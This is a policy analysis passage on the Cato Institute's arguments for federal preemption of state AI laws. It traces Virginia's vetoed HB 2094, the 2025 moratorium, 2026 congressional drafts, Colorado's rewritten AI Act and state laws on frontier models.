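Cato's scholars wanted Congress to act before a patchwork of state AI laws formed. In May 2025, the House passed a budget bill, the "One Big Beautiful Bill Act", that contained a ten-year moratorium on such laws. R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (2025) explained that the moratorium would have barred states, cities and counties from enforcing laws that specifically targeted AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. If the moratorium had become law, it would almost certainly have stopped Virginia from enforcing HB 2094, even if Youngkin had signed the bill.

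Under the Senate Commerce Committee's version, states that kept enforcing their AI laws could have lost billions in federal funds for AI infrastructure and rural internet access, according to the Brennan Center (2025), a legal policy institute that opposed the plan. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* reports that senators then tried a five-year compromise before voting 99 to 1 on July 1 to strike the moratorium.

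Huddleston had backed the idea in her June 12 post, subtitled "Why a Moratorium on State AI Policy Makes Sense". She still supported it in September, after the lopsided vote against it. In her view, it would have let Congress debate national rules "without risking a costly patchwork developing in the interim".

That same month Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, introduced a new moratorium as a separate bill. Cato's post on existing law argues that critics misunderstood such proposals, which it says would block only laws whose "primary purpose" was to regulate AI. Companies that used AI would still be subject to states' general laws on fraud or discrimination. The post also suggests clarifying that a state may update an old law to mention AI without the moratorium blocking that law.

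Much depends on what counts as a "generally applicable" law, and the Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* reports very little agreement among experts on what the term means. If Virginia had amended its Human Rights Act to say that discrimination by software is still discrimination, Cato's suggested wording would protect that amendment. If Virginia had also required employers to test their hiring tools, that duty would apply only to AI and might well not be protected. Such a duty was the main thing HB 2094 would have added to existing law.

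The Cato post on preemption cites two precedents from the early internet, the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 and Section 230. Tech Policy Press replied that the 1998 act was a three-year ban on certain taxes, which makes it a poor parallel for a ten-year ban on most AI laws. Section 230, which generally protects websites from liability for what their users post, is closer in breadth, but in that case Congress wrote a federal rule to replace the state laws it displaced. Congress offered no replacement in 2025, as the Brennan Center complained.

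### Federalism and the states' replies

Cato's scholars want the federal government to overrule state legislatures on AI, which seems odd because libertarians usually prefer decentralised government. Levine grants that state lawmakers are closer to their constituents and repeats the old description of states as "laboratories of democracy", but he titles that passage "States as Mad Scientists". He worries that a state's experiments affect people in other states, who had no vote on them.

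Huddleston argues that states should decide how their own police and agencies use AI, and that Congress should make the rules for interstate business. She also opposes granting any federal agency broad power over AI. Cato's post on preemption criticises a draft executive order against state AI laws on the ground that "Creating 'legislation' by executive order raises concerns regardless of the administration."

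This position is consistent, but it does not clearly apply to HB 2094. When a landlord in Norfolk rejects a tenant from Norfolk, the decision looks local by Huddleston's own test, even if the software came from elsewhere. A simpler reading is that Cato mainly wants light regulation and cares less about which level of government regulates. Its scholars would almost certainly oppose a strict federal AI law, even though it would end the patchwork of state laws.

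Some opponents thought Congress lacked the power to impose the moratorium. Just Security's *AI Governance Needs Federalism, Not a Federally Imposed Moratorium* (2025) called it likely unconstitutional under the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers the Constitution does not give the federal government. The objection is stronger against a bare ban on state laws than against a federal law with its own rules for companies, because Congress can regulate interstate commerce and override state rules that conflict with its own.

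Maldonado's answer to the patchwork complaint was the multistate working group, and the staffing company's short list of extra tasks suggests that the group partly worked. But legislators who start from a shared draft still have to win votes in their own states. Maldonado described her bill to Pluribus News as a balancing act between "competing perspectives that are often diametrically opposed", and many of the concessions that narrowed it also moved it away from Colorado's text.

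Not all state officials agreed with her. The Reason Foundation noted that Jared Polis, the Democratic governor who signed Colorado's law, supported the federal moratorium.

Others defended the states on democratic grounds. In *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (Schneier on Security, 2025), Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier wrote that the complaint about a patchwork of state laws "rings hollow". They worried that under a moratorium AI companies would still have influence in Washington, while state representatives could do nothing for their voters. The GW Regulatory Studies Center gives Tennessee's law as an example of what a moratorium might have prevented. Tennessee was the first state to protect musicians from unauthorised AI copies of their voices.

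In September, the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a foreign policy think tank, judged universal preemption "likely unnecessary for now" but thought that some first federal steps made sense. It also set out opponents' arguments that states' freedom to experiment is worth more than uniformity while AI is changing so fast, and that states already regulate many of the fields where people use AI, such as policing and education.

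Carnegie's "for now" seems right for 2025, when only Colorado had passed a broad law on high-risk AI and that law had not yet taken effect. Huddleston's case would have been much stronger if ten states had passed such laws, each defining a high-risk system differently.

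## Cato's position and state AI law from December 2025 to December 2026

Youngkin's veto kept HB 2094 from adding to the patchwork of state AI laws, but it could not stop other states from passing their own. Opponents of state laws needed Congress or the courts to do that. In December 2025, President Donald Trump tried to speed up the effort with an executive order that threatened states with lawsuits and the loss of federal money over their AI laws.

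### The executive order and the White House framework

Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, called the preemption in Trump's AI executive order "overly broad" (*Ranking Member Cantwell Statement on Trump AI Executive Order*, 2025). She wanted Congress to pass a bipartisan national law instead.

Cato's scholars also preferred a statute, though a different one. The Cato Institute's post on preemption, written while the order was still a draft, pointed out that a later president could quickly revoke such an order and that state laws would stand unless courts ruled against them. It also objected to a plan for the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection regulator, to determine which state laws affect the truthfulness of AI. It argued that a federal ruling on what is true would threaten free speech, just as those state laws might.

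The warning about the order's limits held up fairly well. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, reported in June that the commission's policy statement was more than two months late. The Justice Department's new AI Litigation Task Force had won its first challenge, against Colorado, but the state's attorney general backed down before any judge ruled.

According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), EPIC has contested every federal attempt at preemption since the order. Its claim is correct in that an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, but Colorado's experience suggests that federal lawyers can still help stop a state from enforcing one.

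On March 20, 2026, the White House published a framework recommending that Congress preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and replace them with a "minimally burdensome" national standard. But it also recommended that Congress leave alone state laws that prevent fraud or protect children or consumers, as well as zoning laws that govern where data centres go. Biometric Update, a trade publication, described this as more nuanced than blanket preemption.

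Kevin Frazier, an adjunct research fellow at Cato, welcomed the framework the same day. In a statement released by Cato, he warned that if states kept regulating AI out of fear, the country's hopes for the technology would "drown in red tape". He praised the framework for letting states enforce their existing laws.

A longer Cato Institute post, also from that day, compared AI governance to a five-layer cake of energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. Under this scheme, each layer may need a different mix of federal and state rules, depending on how much regulating that layer affects the whole country. The federal government has its strongest claim to regulate model training. HB 2094 mostly concerned applications, such as a landlord's use of screening software, where the federal claim is weaker.

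The framework does not settle whether it would have spared HB 2094. Virginia could have argued that the bill protected consumers, the term the bill used for the people it covered. Opponents would have answered that impact assessments were the kind of undue burden the White House had in mind. Frazier's emphasis on existing laws suggests that he would have kept Virginia's anti-discrimination law but not a new AI statute.

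The post also raised objections. It expressed doubt that websites can check users' ages without invading their privacy, and it called for Congress to declare that training AI on copyrighted works is fair use, a question the White House had left to the courts. It also criticized the administration's "apparent hypocrisy" in asking Congress to stop officials from coercing AI companies while it was in a dispute with one of them, Anthropic.

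The framework's biggest weakness is how little it offered in exchange for the state laws it would remove. Branch (2026), a lawyer at the consumer group Public Citizen, argued that blocking states before federal standards exist would leave companies free to "test powerful systems on the public". That objection is strongest for hiring, lending and housing, because none of the framework's six parts, on children, communities, creators, free speech, innovation and the workforce, was about software that decides who gets a job or a home.

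A rejected applicant might therefore have lost the protection of a state's notice requirements, with no federal ones to replace them. Cato in effect answers that state attorneys general can use existing laws, but this doesn't solve the problem of detecting violations.

### Cato and the bills in Congress

In 2026, Cato's scholars had to consider several proposals, some much stricter than others, for ending the patchwork of state AI laws. One was the draft TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released in March. The Washington Legal Foundation explained that the draft would have preempted conflicting state laws, and Blackburn said its purpose was to "solve the patchwork of state laws".

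Cato's March post nevertheless used Blackburn's proposal as its example of a "heavy-handed, all-encompassing federal AI statute", which is good evidence that uniformity alone does not satisfy Cato.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft applied to developers of "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, it covered companies with more than $500 million in revenue and would have required them to publish how they handle catastrophic risks. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

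The preemption in the draft Great American AI Act was far narrower than the 2025 moratorium. It would have lasted three years instead of ten, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* described it as focused on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. So if Youngkin had signed HB 2094, Virginia could probably still have enforced most of it under the act, especially the duties on employers and landlords. Whether the act preempted the duties on developers might have been disputed.

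Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, still called federal preemption a "non-starter". In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged the draft the best federal plan for frontier AI safety so far, but harmful on balance because of its "sweeping" preemption.

In *Is There a Federal AI Framework?*, Huddleston (2026) neither endorsed nor rejected the draft, but welcomed it "regardless of its specifics" as a sign that Congress, rather than the states or the president, was taking up AI policy. She repeated four principles she had set out in 2023: check whether existing rules already cover a concern, prevent a patchwork of state laws, teach people about AI, and restrain the government's use of it. She acknowledged that specific problems such as cybersecurity might need narrow rules.

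The proposals grew stricter over the summer and autumn. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft by Senate negotiators that would override state AI laws but also impose a duty of care on AI companies. Preemption might therefore come with a federal version of the duty of care that opponents of HB 2094 had objected to.

Cantwell published her own plan on October 7. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reported that the National Institute of Standards and Technology would set standards for frontier models, with independent audits and continuous testing by the government and outside groups. Developers would have to report safety incidents. The plan also mentioned AI in "consequential decisions", a term used in HB 2094, but it had no legislative text.

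Juan Londoño, a technology policy analyst at Cato, responded two days later in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026). He accepted that a federal framework could benefit both consumers and industry if it was "a unifying, preemptive statute". He called a patchwork "costly, confusing, and self-defeating".

Democrats won the midterm elections in November. On November 13, Londoño (2026) argued in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that members of the new Congress wanted heavy-handed rules but would have to get them past a president who preferred a light touch. Londoño saw an opportunity for a compromise that addressed "core concerns" and left room for innovation.

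This argument again relies on a veto, this time by the president. Youngkin's veto of HB 2094 left Virginia without a high-risk AI law, but if Trump vetoed a federal AI bill, states would keep their AI laws and could add more. The threat of a veto helps Cato only if Congress responds by passing a milder bill, and a Congress that prefers strict rules may wait for another president.

As of early December 2026, Congress does not appear to have preempted state AI laws. On December 2, Arnold and Amdur (2026) still urged in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid* that Congress, rather than the states, take control of a technology so important to national security and foreign relations.

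Since 2025, Cato's scholars have changed their emphasis more than their position. Huddleston then supported a moratorium with no federal rules attached, whereas Londoño now accepts some regulation as part of a national law, perhaps a realistic response to the moratorium's defeat. They still reject separate state regimes and broad federal statutes, and they are wary of what officials might do with new powers. In August, Londoño (2026) criticised the Trump administration in *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* for keeping a plan for testing AI secret. In a Washington Examiner column, Londoño wrote that a light touch did not require the administration to "do nothing", but that it should avoid rigid rules.

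None of them has said in detail which federal duties on AI companies they would accept, so it is hard to tell how far the new willingness to accept a federal law extends to one with real requirements.

### Virginia without Youngkin

Abigail Spanberger, a Democrat, succeeded Youngkin in January 2026. Democrats still controlled the General Assembly, so the main obstacle to a bill like HB 2094 was apparently gone. Maldonado had said before the veto that she was ready to reintroduce her bill.

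It is unclear whether Maldonado introduced a new version of HB 2094. LegiList's *Artificial Intelligence Bills* counts 29 Virginia AI bills in the 2026 session and credits her with two, but neither is known to have been a new version of it. No successor is known to have become law.

The most ambitious AI bill known from that session was Delegate Cliff Hayes's HB 797. According to Virginia Public Access Project's *HB797* (2026), it would have let the state license "independent verification organizations", private bodies that check AI systems against best practice for preventing personal injury and property damage. Unlike HB 2094, it relied on outside assessors and did not target discrimination, so a hiring tool that unfairly rejected people would probably have fallen outside its purpose.

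The House passed HB 797 on February 16. A week later, a Senate committee considered a substitute, Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 797* (2026), which replaced the licences with a request for a study. The Senate passed the bill on March 9 and Spanberger approved it on April 8, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026). The same page records an 18 to 4 vote in which Maldonado and several Republicans supported the bill, a much wider margin than HB 2094 ever won.

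The enacted version of HB 797, in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), directs the Joint Commission on Technology and Science, which advises legislators, to evaluate whether such a scheme would be feasible and what effect it would have. The bill therefore created no duties for AI companies. The law firm Williams Mullen gave the deadline for the commission's report as November 1, 2026.

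Spanberger also signed HB 1186, on the use of AI to teach students. She is not known to have vetoed any AI bill. Ungovr, a legislation-tracking website, reports that legislators postponed HB 635, a chatbot bill, until 2027. It also lists HB 2124 as dead. Youngkin signed that bill, on AI-made content, the day he vetoed HB 2094, but the General Assembly had to pass it again and did not.

On September 18, Spanberger created an AI task force by executive order. Youngkin had created one the same way, and Maldonado's complaint about executive orders applies to both. Spanberger, a Democrat, has also written to Congress asking for national rules on AI. That puts her fairly close to Cato on which government should act, although she may well want stricter rules than its scholars do.

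The veto stopped HB 2094 in 2025, but it is probably not the only reason Virginia has no broad AI law. In the 2026 session, with a governor from the same party as the bill's sponsor, legislators turned even a licensing scheme for private assessors into a study.

### Colorado never applied the law Virginia copied

Colorado's legislators had postponed their 2024 law, the model for HB 2094, from February 1 to June 30, 2026. HB 2094 would have taken effect one day later.

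Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued on April 9 to block the Colorado law on constitutional grounds. Two weeks later, the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, and Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement. McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked* reported that on April 27 a federal magistrate judge ordered the state not to enforce the law. Since the attorney general had already agreed to a pause, the order is weak evidence that the law was unconstitutional.

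Legislators introduced a replacement, SB 26-189, on May 1, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 14. The lawsuit surely added to the pressure but was not the only reason. McDermott noted that the new bill followed recommendations from a working group that Polis had convened the previous autumn, months before xAI sued. EPIC wrote in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that Polis had signed the original with "reservations" and that attempts to amend it had failed in 2025.

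The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) concluded that "the 2024 Colorado AI Act will not take effect". Nobody will know what the Act would have cost companies or how much discrimination it would have exposed, so neither side can use it to confirm its predictions about Virginia's HB 2094.

Colorado's replacement law still regulates consequential decisions. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, it drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments but keeps duties on transparency, disclosure and record-keeping. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* reports that the law also drops the risk management programmes and makes developers liable only for uses they intended, marketed or agreed to by contract.

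| | Virginia HB 2094 | Colorado SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's part in the decision | Principal basis | Materially influences it |
| Duty of reasonable care | Yes | No |
| Risk management programme | Required | Not required |
| Impact assessment | Required | Not required |
| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1,000, or $10,000 if wilful | $20,000 |
| Start date | July 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |

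Colorado's new law thus requires less of each company than HB 2094 would have, but it probably covers more companies. For example, a ranking that a recruiter reads and weighs could "materially influence" a hiring decision without being its principal basis.

Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) compared the new consumer rights to those in the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the 1970 federal law on credit reports. Goodwin expected many businesses to keep using AI governance standards anyway, because they will have to explain AI-assisted decisions and may need to show that they took reasonable care. Businesses may therefore save less than it seems by dropping the formal programmes.

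If Youngkin had signed HB 2094, the staffing company with offices in Richmond and Denver would now have to write a risk programme and an impact assessment for Virginia alone, and also prepare for Colorado's different notices and explanations. Virginia's clause accepting assessments written for other laws would not help, because Colorado no longer requires any. This supports Cato's position, since two states began with nearly the same text and one of them rewrote its law within two years. But Colorado's rewrite removed duties, whereas critics of a patchwork of state laws usually warn that duties will accumulate.

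SB 26-189 was not yet in force in early December 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) cautioned in May that xAI's lawsuit, then pending, could delay the law's effective date beyond January 1, 2027.

### State laws on frontier models

While Colorado retreated, other states began to regulate the companies that build the most powerful models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, six months after the Virginia veto, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. According to Center Forward (2026), a policy group, the law requires developers of advanced models to publish risk assessments and safety disclosures and to report incidents, and it protects employee whistleblowers. New York also has a law for such developers. Illinois legislators had passed one that was awaiting the governor's signature when the Future of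 Privacy Forum compared it with the Great American AI Act.

These laws apply to the developers of a few very capable models and are meant to prevent catastrophes, such as an AI system helping someone build a weapon or escaping its developer's control. They have almost nothing to do with the subject of HB 2094, which could have applied to a small letting agency. A company could comply fully with California's law even if an employer used the company's model to reject applicants because of their age.

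Cato's argument for federal rules is stronger for frontier AI laws, because a frontier developer sells the same model in every state and cannot easily build a separate one for California. But these laws have not diverged as much as the patchwork argument suggests. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state proposals failed, and that those that passed were more modest and matched what the industry was already doing.

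The Future of Privacy Forum also found that Obernolte and Trahan had built many of the states' safety provisions into their federal draft. The 2025 moratorium would probably have stopped California from enforcing SB 53 for ten years, and Congress would have had much less experience to draw on when writing a national law.
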